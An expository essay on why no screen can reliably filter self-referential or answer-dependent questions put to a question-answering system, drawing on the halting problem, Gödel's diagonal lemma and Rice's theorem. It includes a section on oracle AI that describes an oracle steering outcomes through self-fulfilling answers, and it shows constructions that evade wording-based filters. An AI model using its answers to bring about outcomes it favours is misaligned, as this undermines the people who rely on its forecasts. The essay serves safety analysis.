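# Why question-answering systems cannot reliably screen out self-referential questions

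## What it would mean to screen out self-referential questions

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question and returns an answer, which may be yes, no or a probability. Most questions are about something other than the system, such as the weather or a theorem, and the system's reply does not change the right answer. Self-referential questions are about the system's own reply to them, whether or not their wording shows it. Any answer the system can give to some of these questions is wrong, however much it knows and however fast it computes. The obvious remedy is a screen, which is a procedure that inspects each question before the system answers it and either passes or refuses it. The theorems that limit such screens come from mathematical logic and the theory of computation, and most date from the 1930s to the 1950s.

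The simplest troublesome case is "Will you answer no to this question?" If the system answers yes, it is wrong because it has claimed that its answer will be no. If it answers no, it is wrong because it has denied that its answer will be no.

It could also abstain by giving a declared reply that contains no answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a predictor that can return "noprediction" in place of a probability. A system that abstains has stated nothing false, but because it has not answered "no", the correct answer to the question is now "no", and the system did not give it. Puzzle solvers find this option quickly. In *question you can't answer* (2002), a thread on a mathematics forum, one contributor rephrased the puzzle as "Is 'no' your one-word answer to this question?" and answered "Maybe". Another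 objected that only yes and no should count.

The system cannot correctly answer "Will you answer no?", but a bystander can once the system has responded. For example, anyone who watches the system abstain can truthfully report that it did not answer no. In older paradoxes such as Grelling's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, nobody can answer without contradiction. A word is heterological if it lacks the property it expresses. "German" is heterological because it is not a German word. Grelling's paradox asks whether "heterological" is itself heterological, and both yes and no lead to a contradiction.

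Answering with a probability doesn't avoid the problem either. A system might be asked, "Will the probability you give in reply to this question be below one half?" If it gives a figure below one half, the true answer is yes and the figure should have been 1; otherwise, the true answer is no and the figure should have been 0.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a general version, that for every device that draws yes-or-no conclusions, there is a yes-or-no question that no setup can guarantee it will answer correctly. Wolpert's example is a computer in a deterministic universe that displays its answer at noon. Take every possible state of the universe at noon in which the display reads yes, and work out the state each would lead to at one o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside this set of later states. It will be outside exactly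 when the display did not read yes at noon, so the question amounts to "Will you answer no?" More computing power does not help, even if it exceeds what any real computer could have. Neither does loading the correct answer into the computer beforehand, because that answer is correct only if the display shows the other one.

### Four kinds of question

Only some questions about a reply are like this. We can identify them by working out what the correct answer would be after each possible reply.

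| Question | Correct answer if the system replies yes | Correct answer if it replies no | Replies that turn out right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will your answer be in English? (put to a system that writes only English) | yes | yes | yes |
| Will you answer no to this question? | no | yes | neither |
| Will you answer yes to this question? | yes | no | both |
| Will share prices rise? (traders follow the forecast) | yes | no | both |
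| Will the new road pass the village? (the builders defy the forecast) | no | yes | neither |

The question about English mentions the reply but is harmless, because the reply cannot change the correct answer. Researchers deliberately ask language models harmless questions like this. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of how well such models can predict themselves, the model must name the first, second or third word it would output if it answered a given question normally. The prediction and the normal answer are separate outputs, so the prediction does not change the word it is about, and the researchers can check whether the two match.

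An answer-dependent question is one whose correct answer changes with the reply. If the system can reply only yes or no, this can happen in two ways. The correct answer can always be the opposite of the reply, which makes the question unanswerable because either reply would be wrong. Or the correct answer can always match the reply, as with "Will you answer yes?" Either reply is then correct, but neither the question nor the facts determine which one the system should give.

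The questions about shares and the road never mention the system. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted system that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road while the construction team reads the map and builds the road so as to prove it wrong. Both questions are innocently worded, and the cases differ only in how readers respond to the answer.

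An answer-dependent question can still have exactly one right answer, rather than none or two, at least when the reply is a number. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) ran a small experiment in which a neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once a prediction became public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the network publicly predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8 and the prediction was wrong. The only correct public prediction for that company was 10.5, which would have led to a profit of 10.5 (4.2 plus 6.3). A capable enough system could work out that figure.

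### What the screen is for

A screen could try to refuse all self-referential questions or only unanswerable ones. A screen for self-reference has to refuse the question about English and the word-prediction task, although a system can answer both correctly. A screen for unanswerable questions has to allow both, as well as "Will you answer yes?" Screening for unanswerable questions is harder, because it requires establishing what the correct answer would be after each reply, which the wording alone doesn't show. For the question about the road, the screen has to know the temper of the construction team. A screen for self-reference can't rely on words like "you" and "this question" either, since a question can refer to a system through arithmetic or program code without naming it.

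People who hope to build oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* defines as AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, have the most reason to want a screen. Such a system should have few ways to do harm, but it can still affect the world through answers that people act on. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 would make that figure correct, and so would announcing 0.8, though only precariously. The founder's question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among these figures, yet the choice affects her future, and a capable system could make such choices to bring about outcomes it favours. Rubi and Johannes worry especially about oracles that developers score on accuracy, since these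 have an incentive to give whichever self-fulfilling answer makes the world easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers do not depend on anyone knowing the reply, and consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. A screen that passed only the recommended questions would remove this influence without requiring anyone to trust the oracle's motives. Listing such questions in advance is less promising. When the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, invited suggestions in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one commenter pointed out that whether a question is safe could depend on the oracle's design, its background knowledge and what people do with the answer.

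A screen that caught only unanswerable questions would be too narrow for these builders. It would miss the founder's question, which is a problem because it has three self-consistent answers.

Whatever the target, a reliable screen has to meet three demands:

1. It refuses every target question.
2. It refuses no other question.
3. It always reaches a verdict.

The difficulty is in meeting all three requirements at once, since dropping any one of them makes the task easy. A screen that refuses everything is fast and lets no target question through, but it makes the system behind it unusable. A screen that passes everything never turns away a harmless question, but it also lets every target question through. A screen that searches until it proves a question to be harmless or a target makes no mistakes, as long as its proofs are sound, but it may never finish on some questions.

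### Programs as texts, and the halting problem

Proving something about every possible screen requires treating programs as objects that other programs can examine. A program is text, so another program can take it as input, as compilers and virus scanners routinely do.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, set out the idea before electronic computers existed. Turing wrote the instructions of his abstract machines in seven characters: A, C, D, L, R, N and the semicolon. The string "DADDCRDAA;" means "in state 1, on a blank square, print symbol 1, move right and go to state 2". Replacing A with 1, C with 2, and so on up to 7 for the semicolon turns this instruction into 3133253117. A complete machine becomes one long whole number, from which anyone can recover the instructions. Turing also designed a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine as input and computes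 whatever that machine would compute.

Questions can have numbers too. If the letter a has the code 11, b has 12 and so on up to 36 for z, then "no" becomes 2425. With 37 for a space and 38 for a question mark, "Will you answer no to this question?" becomes a single 72-digit number (ignoring the capital letter). Splitting the number into pairs of digits recovers the text. So a claim about numbers can also be a claim about questions, or about the programs that answer them.

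The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever, like one that counts upwards without end. It is the best-known example of an undecidable problem about programs, meaning one that no program can solve correctly in every case.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual short proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use it to build a program, q, that takes the text of a program p as input. The new program uses the checker to determine whether p would halt when given its own text. If the checker answers yes, q loops forever, and if it answers no, q halts. When q runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if the checker answers that it halts, and halts if the checker answers that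 it doesn't. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Since q halts exactly when the checker replies no, asking the checker whether q halts is in effect asking it "Will you answer no?", even though q is an ordinary program and the question has no "you" in it.

Strachey (1965) gave an even shorter proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. It uses a routine P that loops forever if the checker classifies P as terminating and returns otherwise. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the word "halt" nor this self-referential argument there. Turing proved a close equivalent, that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

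The theorem allows checkers that are useful but imperfect. One such checker runs the program and replies yes when it stops. It never gives a wrong answer, but it never replies about programs that run forever. Adding a time limit guarantees a reply, but the checker then misclassifies some slow programs as endless.

A checker that runs forever on q also fails. Since q waits for the checker's output, q runs forever too, so the correct answer is that q does not halt, and the checker never gives it. A system that abstains on "Will you answer no?" similarly fails to give the correct answer, but its user knows that no answer is coming, whereas someone waiting for the checker cannot tell whether it is stuck or slow.

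## Questions about numbers and programs that refer to the system without naming it

The simplest screen is a list of forbidden expressions. It rejects every question that contains "you", "this question" or the system's name, and passes everything else. It always gives a result, and it catches "Will you answer no to this question?" It also rejects "Can you name the capital of Peru?" Its makers might accept unnecessary rejections like this if the list caught every self-referential question, but an asker can replace each forbidden expression with something else that refers to the same thing.

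As the lecture notes *Self-reference Theorem* explain, the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine built a version of the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") that doesn't use the word "this". His sentence consists of a phrase in quotation marks followed by the same phrase without them. The phrase is "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation". The sentence is true if appending the phrase to its own quotation produces a falsehood. But appending it produces the same sentence, so the sentence is true exactly if it is false.

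The same notes point out that any other property can take the place of falsehood. One such property is getting the reply "no", which leads to a question like this:

> Will the reply be no to the question made of the following words, then the same words in quotation marks, then a question mark: "Will the reply be no to the question made of the following words, then the same words in quotation marks, then a question mark:"?

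The question's instructions spell out which question it is about. Copying the quoted words, adding them again in quotation marks, and finishing with a question mark reproduces the question above letter for letter. The question therefore puts a system in the same position as "Will you answer no to this question?", even though it gets past the list of forbidden expressions.

If the screen's makers add "reply" and "quotation marks" to their list, the asker can use arithmetic instead of words.

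### The diagonal lemma

A formula such as "x is even" has a gap, marked by x, and becomes a sentence when a number fills the gap. By the diagonal lemma, for every arithmetic formula F(x) with one gap, there is a sentence G, whose number is g, such that the theory in use proves "G if and only if F(g)". In other words, whatever property F expresses, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own number has that property.

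Serény (2006), in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, proves this for Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about addition and multiplication. Robinson arithmetic is too weak to prove that 0 + x = x for every x, as Cantone, Omodeo and Savino (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*. Stronger theories prove everything it proves, so the lemma also holds for Peano arithmetic, which adds mathematical induction. Restricting a system to elementary arithmetic therefore does not keep out self-referential questions.

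The proof is short, but many logicians find it mysterious. Serény quotes one who sees "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality" in it. The proof is easier to follow with Quine's phrase in mind, because a formula replaces the phrase and the formula's number replaces the quotation.

1. Define a function d that writes a formula's own number into its gap. If n is the number of a formula, d(n) is the number of the sentence that results. In the two-digit code used earlier for letters, "x is even" has the number 343719293715321524. The function turns this into the number of the sentence "343719293715321524 is even", which happens to be true.
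2. A program can compute d by decoding the number, filling the gap and encoding the result. Robinson arithmetic can express every function that a program can compute. It therefore has a formula D(x, y) that means "y is d(x)", and for each particular n it proves that d(n) is the only number that fits.
3. Let H(x) be the formula "there is a y such that D(x, y) and F(y)". In plain words, H(x) means that d(x) has the property F.
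4. H(x) is a formula with one gap, so it has a number, h. Write h into the gap and let G be the resulting sentence, H(h).
5. By the definition of d, d(h) is the number of the sentence that results from writing h into the gap of H. That sentence is G, so d(h) = g.
6. G means that d(h) has the property F. Since d(h) is g, G is equivalent to F(g), and the theory can prove each step.

The construction is not circular, because H is complete before anyone works out h, and h is fixed before anyone writes down G. Going through H makes the sentence refer to itself. Filling the gap in F with F's own number would only produce a sentence about F. For example, "343719293715321524 is even" is about the formula "x is even", not about itself.

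Let F(x) be "the system answers no to the question numbered x", where the question whether a sentence is true has the same number as the sentence. F(x) is a formula of arithmetic. The system is a program, and a finished run of a program is a finite list of steps, which a number can encode just as it can encode a text. Checking whether a number encodes a correct run on question x that ends in "no" is mechanical. F(x) therefore means that there is a number with a certain checkable relation to x. Written out in full, it consists of numerals, variables, plus and multiplication signs and a few logical symbols, and the system appears in it only as a very large number.

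The lemma supplies a sentence G that is true if and only if the system answers no to G. Asking the system whether G is true therefore amounts to asking "Will you answer no to this question?" Both yes and no are wrong. If the system abstains, G is false, so the correct answer is no.

Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, prove a related result about sentences that are true exactly when an evaluator does not accept them. An evaluator that never errs must leave such a sentence undecided, and the sentence is then true. Their argument makes no assumption about how the evaluator works, so it covers evaluators that no computer could run. It does not establish that such a sentence exists for a given evaluator, but the diagonal lemma provides one for any evaluator that is a program.

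### How Gödel got past a ban on self-reference

Kurt Gödel published the construction in 1931, using "x is the number of an unprovable sentence" as the formula F. The resulting sentence is true exactly when it has no proof. If the theory proves only truths, the sentence is true and the theory cannot prove it. Rudolf Carnap published the first general version of the lemma in 1934.

Gödel's target was the system of *Principia Mathematica*, from which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had taken care to exclude self-reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Principia Mathematica*, they introduced the ramified theory of types to avoid Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The theory bars a collection from containing anything that can be defined only in terms of the whole collection.

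Gödel's sentence breaks none of these rules, because it is about numbers, which the rules allow. The code that links numbers to sentences is not part of the language that Whitehead and Russell regulated. In a footnote that Kripke (2020) quotes in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, Gödel denied that the sentence involves any "faulty circularity". The sentence states that a certain formula is unprovable, and it turns out only afterwards, "so to speak by chance", that this formula is the sentence itself.

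Kripke shows that Gödel's theorem can also be proved with a sentence that refers to itself by name. He adds a new name, a, to the language of arithmetic, along with an axiom under which a stands for the number of the sentence "a is unprovable". The name adds no power, because replacing it throughout a proof with the numeral it stands for gives a proof in the original system. So a screen that forbids names still lets an asker use numerals to do everything the names did.

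### Programs that use their own code

A program can get hold of its own text without opening the file that contains it. The usual demonstration is a quine, which is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from anywhere. Programmers named these programs after Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
a = 'print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)'
print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)
```

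The first line stores a piece of text under the name a. The second line is the same text, run as instructions. The first instruction prints "a =" and then the stored text in quotation marks, which the function repr adds. This reproduces the first line. The second instruction prints the stored text without the marks, which reproduces the second line. As in Quine's sentence, the same words are quoted once and used once.

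A program can do more with its own text than print it. The second line could instead join the two pieces, keep the result in memory, and count its letters or pass it to another program. The programmer only has to make the same change to the quoted text in the first line.

The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, shows in general that any program can be rewritten to obtain and use its own code. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) states the theorem as follows. For every mechanical procedure h that turns each program text into another program text, there is a program N that behaves exactly as h(N) does. If h turns any text y into a program that performs some task on y, then N performs that task on its own text. If the task is printing, N is a quine.

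The proof uses the same technique as the diagonal lemma. Let S be a program that takes a program m and writes out, but does not run, the program "Run m on m's own text, apply h to the result, and run what comes out." When S is given its own text, it writes out a program N: "Run S on S's own text, apply h to the result, and run what comes out." Running S on its own text produces N, so N applies h to N and runs h(N), as the theorem requires.

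With this tool, an asker who has the code of a question-answering system can write a program P that does the following:

1. It obtains its own text.
2. It writes out the question "Does the following program ever halt?", followed by that text.
3. It runs a copy of the system, whose code it contains, on this question.
4. It halts if the copy replies no. If the copy replies yes or abstains, P loops forever.

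The asker then puts the same question, "Does P halt?", to the system itself. If the system answers yes, its copy inside P also answers yes, so P loops forever. If it answers no, P halts. Both answers are wrong. If it abstains, P loops forever and the correct answer is no.

P closely resembles the program q in the proof about the halting problem, except that P generates its own text instead of receiving it as input. The question is therefore about one self-contained program. It also covers any screen in front of the system, because the copy of the system inside P includes the screen, and a refusal by the screen counts as an abstention.

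### A question about one equation

Refusing all questions about whether programs halt would not screen out every self-referential question, because questions about halting have exact counterparts in school algebra. It would also turn away many ordinary requests from programmers.

A polynomial equation sets a sum of products of unknowns and whole numbers equal to some value. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has an integer solution (x = 3 and y = 2, for example), while 2x − 4y = 1 has none, because its left side is always even. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had worked on for years. The proof gives a procedure for turning any program into a polynomial equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program halts.

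An equation can stand in for a program. Suppose that a program tries 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors of some whole number n greater than 1, halts if it finds one smaller than n, and otherwise loops forever. It halts exactly if n is not prime. The corresponding equation is (x + 2)(y + 2) = n, where x and y are whole numbers from zero upwards. For n = 15 it has the solution x = 1 and y = 3, and for n = 13 it has none. Every whole number from zero upwards is a sum of four squares, so one can also allow negative values by replacing x with a² + b² + c² + d², doing the same for y, and letting the new unknowns be any integers. By the theorem, every program has such an equation, even if its task has nothing to do with arithmetic.

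A system might abstain on "Does P halt?" but answer the question about P's equation, and P's behaviour would then not depend on that answer. A new version of P therefore works out its own equation, E, from its own text and runs the copy of the system on the question "Does E have a solution in integers?" As before, it halts only if the reply is no.

| Reply to "Does E have a solution?" | What P does | Correct answer | Result |
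|---|---|---|---|
| yes | loops forever | no | the reply is wrong |
| no | halts | yes | the reply is wrong |
| abstention | loops forever | no | the system has stated nothing false, but has not given the correct answer |
| none, because the system runs forever | waits forever | no | the asker never learns that no answer is coming |

The question asks whether an equation has a solution, and it doesn't mention a person, a machine, a reply or a program. Only its enormous length sets it apart from other questions of this kind. A filter that checks only wording must either block all such questions or let this one through, and no program can correctly tell in every case which equations are dangerous.

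Cantone and colleagues explain that a true existence claim in arithmetic has a finite certificate. If the system answers no, P halts, and E has a solution that anyone can check by multiplying and adding. A claim that no solution exists covers infinitely many candidates and may have no such certificate. But someone who knows how E was built and sees the system abstain can conclude that E has no solution.

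The correct answer to a question of pure arithmetic can depend on the system's reply. Whether the equation has a solution is a mathematical fact, but so is what the system does with a given input, because the system is a fixed program. Suppose that it abstains on E. Its builders can then change the code so that it answers no to E, and the new version will be right about E. This does not solve the problem, because E came from the old code. The new code has an equation of its own, and the new version can do no better on that equation than the old version did on E.

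### Secrecy and length

The constructions above use the system's code. One practical objection is that the asker may not have the code, and another is that it may be too long to fit into a question.

Keeping the code secret makes a deliberate attack harder. An outsider who does not know the code cannot write P or work out E, and the chance that someone will find the right equation by accident is negligible. Secrecy stops protecting the system if the operator publishes the code, an employee misuses it or a thief copies it. It can also fail if the system can read its own files, because a user can then ask it to write the question.

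But secrecy cannot make a screen infallible. E is one of the polynomial equations whether or not anyone has identified it as the troublesome one, so the claim that the system correctly answers every question about equations is false even if nobody can name the exception.

A related defence is to make the system unpredictable. P works because the copy gives the same reply as the original. If the system draws on random numbers or on its memory of earlier conversations, P has to include those too. If fresh random numbers come from a physical source such as electrical noise, the copy may reply no while the original replies yes, so the original can be right, but only by luck.

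Length is a stronger objection for the systems people use today. A language model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A question of a million words takes up about six megabytes, so the model is more than thirty thousand times too big to fit in one. Nearly all of the length of G comes from the system itself. With the two-digit code, the number of H has twice as many digits as H has characters, so writing it into a single gap makes G only about three times as long as H.

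The asker could try to shorten the code. If a small program can generate the system's code, P only has to contain that program and can rebuild the system before running it. A program of a few pages is short enough to include in P, even if it runs for years. For a trained language model, the generating program would have to include the training data or a way of producing it, which is usually enormous as well.

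When questions have a maximum length, this objection is correct in principle as well as in practice. Only finitely many questions have at most a million characters. Those about fixed numbers and self-contained programs have fixed correct answers, so a complete list of the answers exists, and a system that used the list would never be wrong about those questions. This is consistent with the argument about P because the list is far longer than any question on it, so no question can contain it. A short program could not generate the list either, because P would then fit within the limit and the list would be wrong about P. But nobody could compile such a list, and there is no general method for working out its entries.

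A short question can refer to the system by its location, such as "the computer in room 12", without containing any code, so neither secrecy nor length protects against it.

### Are these questions really about themselves?

Logicians disagree about whether a sentence produced by the diagonal lemma refers to itself. Heck (2007), in *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic*, points out that such a sentence, G, does so only by description. G means roughly that the sentence obtained by writing h into the gap of H has the property F, and that sentence is G itself. Heck compares G to a sentence in bold italics on page 5 of the article, according to which the only sentence in bold italics on page 5 is not true.

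If the language has extra symbols for functions such as d, a stronger version of the lemma applies. It provides an expression t that stands for the number of the sentence F(t), so the sentence refers to itself directly. According to Heck, the theories with and without these symbols have equal deductive strength. The same question can therefore refer to itself directly in one notation and by description in another.

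Provable equivalence is too weak a test of self-reference. The sentence 0 = 0 is provably equivalent to "0 = 0 is provable", since both are provable, but nobody would take 0 = 0 to be about itself. A stricter test, which goes back to work by Georg Kreisel and Leon Henkin in the 1950s, requires the sentence to have the form F(t), where t stands for that very sentence. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, gives two sentences that pass this test: "A = A", labelled A, and "B = A", labelled B. Each seems to ascribe to itself the property of being identical with A, but only the first is true.

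Halbach and Visser (2014) find in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* that the behaviour of self-referential sentences depends on the code, the formula that expresses the property and how the self-reference arises. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) show in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* that, under the strict test, a sentence whose formula has n places for t can count as ascribing up to 2ⁿ − 1 properties to itself. They propose further conditions to exclude sentences that pass the test by accident.

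Leitgeb (2002), in *What Is a Self-Referential Sentence?*, doubts that any simple definition will work. One natural definition counts a sentence as self-referential if it contains an expression that refers to it, but then the result depends on wording. For example, "Is it true that snow is either white or not white, or that you will answer no to this question?" refers to itself, but the logically equivalent "Is snow either white or not white?" does not. Leitgeb considers counting a sentence as self-referential if it is equivalent to one that refers to itself. Every sentence might then qualify, since anyone can produce an equivalent sentence by adding a self-referring clause that has no logical effect. Requiring all of a sentence's equivalents to refer to themselves might leave no self-referential sentences. A definition based on equivalences like the one in the diagonal lemma also counts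 virtually every sentence as self-referential. Leitgeb concludes that the question of what makes a sentence self-referential either needs much more philosophical work or is ill-posed.

The dispute doesn't affect the system's problem, because the proof that both yes and no are wrong uses only the equivalence between G and F(g), whatever G is about. But it matters to the makers of a screen, who have to specify what the screen should detect. If it detects expressions that refer to the question, it will block the harmless question about snow and pass the one about E. If it treats equivalent questions alike, it may block every question.

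Even a screen that caught every self-referential question would let through some sets of questions that the system cannot answer correctly. *Paradox without Self-Reference* (Yablo, 1993) describes an endless list of sentences, each of which means that all the later ones are untrue. None of them refers to itself, but there is no consistent way to call each one true or untrue. A similar list can be made of questions, where question n is "Will the system answer no to every question on the list with a number above n?" Suppose the system answers every question with yes or no and is always right. If it answers yes to question 5, for example, it must answer no to question 6 and every later question. But then the correct answer to question 6 is yes, because all the answers after it are no. The same contradiction follows from a yes to any other question, so the system must always answer no. In that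 case, the correct answer to question 1 is yes. A system that answers every question on the list therefore gets at least one wrong, even though each question is only about replies to other questions.

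## A question on which any given screen is wrong

Checking the wording of a question fails because an asker can always reword it. A more ambitious screen would analyse what the question means. It could examine the programs and equations in the question, run the programs for a while and try to prove theorems about them. Whatever method such a screen uses, if it always reaches a verdict, there is a question on which it is wrong, and anyone who has the code of both the screen and the system can write that question down.

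The question is "Does R print yes?", followed by the text of R, a program that does the following:

1. It obtains its own text, as the recursion theorem allows, and writes out the question about itself.
2. It runs a copy of the screen on that question.
3. If the screen refuses the question, R prints yes.
4. If the screen passes the question, R runs a copy of the system on it. R prints no if the system answers yes, and yes if the system answers no or abstains.

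If the screen refuses the question, R prints yes, so the correct answer is yes, as anyone can confirm by running R. The copy of the system inside R never starts, so the system could have answered yes without affecting what R prints. The screen has therefore refused an answerable question. If the screen passes the question, R prints the opposite of whatever the system answers, so the screen has let through a question the system cannot answer correctly.

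A screen might refuse every question about a program containing the system's code. It would then refuse the question about R, which contains that code. This refusal is wrong, because R then prints yes without using the code. The makers might improve the screen so that it passes programs whose copy of the system never runs. But, as with the equation E, changing the code does not help, because the improved screen is wrong about its own version of R.

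The program P in the previous section treated the screen and the system as a single unit and showed only that the unit fails to give a correct answer. R queries them separately, which shows that the error is in the screen's verdict.

### Whether the refusal is a mistake

The screen's makers can object that the screen was right to refuse the question. R's output depends on the screen's verdict, and a refusal is one of the replies the user can receive. The correct answer is yes after a refusal and no after the reply "yes". If refusals count as replies, the correct answer changes with the reply, so the question is answer-dependent and the screen was supposed to refuse it.

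This objection succeeds against R. The refusal is an error if the screen is meant to catch only questions that the system would get wrong if they reached it. But if the screen is meant to catch every question whose correct answer depends on the system's reply, counting a refusal as a reply, then the refusal is not an error, and R does not rule out a perfect screen. Ruling one out requires a program whose question is sometimes harmless under both definitions and sometimes harmful under both, with no general way to tell which.

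### A perfect screen would solve the halting problem

Suppose that programs can consult the system, screen included, through a special instruction called ASK, which returns yes, no or a refusal. Take any program M that does not contain ASK, and use its text to write a longer program, T:

1. T runs M.
2. If M halts, T uses ASK to put the question "Does T print yes?" to the system, along with T's own text.
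3. If the reply is yes, T prints no. If the reply is no or a refusal, T prints yes.

| Reply to "Does T print yes?" | Correct answer if M halts | Correct answer if M runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| refusal | yes | no |

If M halts, both yes and no are wrong. If M runs forever, T never reaches the ASK instruction or prints anything, so the correct answer is no, whatever the system replies. The question is answer-dependent exactly when M halts, whether or not refusals count as replies.

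A perfect screen would therefore refuse the question if M halts and pass it if M runs forever. Anyone could then find out whether M halts, without running M or T, by writing out T and submitting the question to the screen. This would solve the halting problem for every ordinary program. Since no program can do that, there is no perfect screen.

The argument works only if M does not contain ASK. Suppose instead that M uses ASK to ask the system the question about T, and halts only if the reply is no. If the screen refuses the question, M runs forever. But the question is still answer-dependent, because the reply "no" would have made M halt and T print yes. The refusal would therefore be correct, but it would not show that M halts.

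A screen can easily check whether a program's text contains ASK, but whether the reply to ASK ever makes a difference is undecidable. If the screen refuses every question about a program that contains ASK, it will never miss a T whose M halts. But it will also refuse the question when M is a two-line program that only loops, even though the ASK after the loop can never run.

### Rice's theorem and disguised copies

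ASK marks the point where the reply enters the program, which helps the screen. R contained copies of the screen and the system without any such mark, and an asker can disguise a copy by rewriting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that every computable function has infinitely many programs, since one can always add steps that cancel out, such as adding a number and then subtracting it. No list of known copies can be complete, so the screen would have to recognise copies by what they do.

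Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a certain kind of property. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided that it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. "Prints yes for at least one input" is a property of this kind. "Contains the word ASK" is not, because two programs can compute the same thing even if only one contains the word.

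Yanofsky derives Rice's theorem from the recursion theorem in a few lines. Suppose that a checker can decide the property, and that program A has the property and program B lacks it. A program N can obtain its own text and run the checker on it. If the checker finds that N has the property, N then computes exactly what B computes, and so lacks it. Otherwise, N computes exactly what A computes, and so has it. The checker is wrong about N either way. N has the same design as R, with the checker in place of the screen.

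Some programs give the same reply as the system to every question and others don't, and whether a program does so depends only on what it computes. No screen can therefore pick out all the disguised copies and nothing else. Rice's paper also rules out a weaker tool, a program that lists every exact copy and nothing else. If a suspect program and the system both always reply, running them side by side will eventually reveal any difference, but a million matching replies do not prove that the next one will match.

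### What it means to depend on a reply

Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, and whether a program consults the system is not one of them. Suppose the screen refuses the question about R, so R prints yes. A one-line program that prints yes computes the same thing without consulting anything.

It is also unclear what "depends on the reply" means for a program like R. The copy of the system inside R is a fixed program, so asking what R would print if the copy gave a different reply is asking about a mathematical impossibility.

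A definition by intervention avoids this problem. The test is to replace the program's reply with each possible reply in turn, leave everything else alone, and see whether the correct answer changes. The same test works for the mapmaker's road if we change the route on the map, keep the same contrary builders, and see where the road goes.

Under this definition, the program in the question becomes a program that takes the reply as its input. Whether the correct answer changes with that input depends only on what the new program computes. Some programs ignore the input and others reverse it, so Rice's theorem applies. Like T, the theorem shows that no screen can decide in every case whether the reply matters.

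The screen has to know where in a program to intervene. ASK marks the place, but if the program contains a hidden copy of the system, the screen has to find the copy first, which brings back the problem of recognising equivalent programs. Matching replies are not enough to identify a copy. A one-line program that always prints "no" agrees with the system on every question the system answers with "no", but nobody would call it a copy. A program might also contain only the part of the system that handles one question, and it is unclear whether that part counts as a copy. For self-contained programs, "Does this depend on the system's reply?" has no definite answer until someone decides what counts as a copy.

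### Why the errors never run out

The makers of a screen can easily repair a single known error by adding the question to a list of exceptions. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) uses such repairs to show that every program for testing whether other programs halt fails infinitely often. The halting theorem guarantees that each repaired tester still fails on another case, which the original tester also got wrong. However, no single case makes every tester fail, because a tester can be repaired for any given case.

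A screen that always reaches a verdict and never lets an answer-dependent question through must refuse infinitely many harmless questions. If it refused only finitely many, a new screen could store them in a list, pass every question on the list, and otherwise give the old screen's verdict. The new screen would be perfect, which is impossible.

A screen that always reaches a verdict and never refuses a harmless question must miss infinitely many answer-dependent questions. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of those questions to refuse would make it perfect, but no screen can be perfect.

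A correct finite list exists even if nobody knows which questions belong on it, as Valmari points out for halting testers. The halting theorem rules out every perfect screen, even one that nobody could find.

A screen that misses nothing lets the question about T through only if M runs forever, and it still refuses the question for infinitely many programs M that never halt. A screen that refuses nothing harmless lets through infinitely many questions in which M eventually halts. Running a program for longer before giving up reduces the number of mistakes but cannot eliminate them. Valmari describes a tester that runs a program for up to 9 to the power 9ⁿ steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input in characters. When n is 2, this is already a 78-digit number. The tester answers yes if the program halts in that time, no if the program returns to an earlier state and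 is therefore in a loop, and "I don't know" otherwise. It still fails on infinitely many programs.

A screen could also have a third verdict, "unsure", but someone must then decide whether to send those questions on to the system. Refusing them turns away harmless questions, and passing them lets harmful ones through. Screens that rank questions by level refuse some harmless questions in order to catch every harmful one.

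### What the theorems leave open

A screen can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only ten of them are among the first billion whole numbers. The theorems therefore allow a screen that is right about nearly every question, and researchers have investigated whether the halting problem can be solved for nearly every program.

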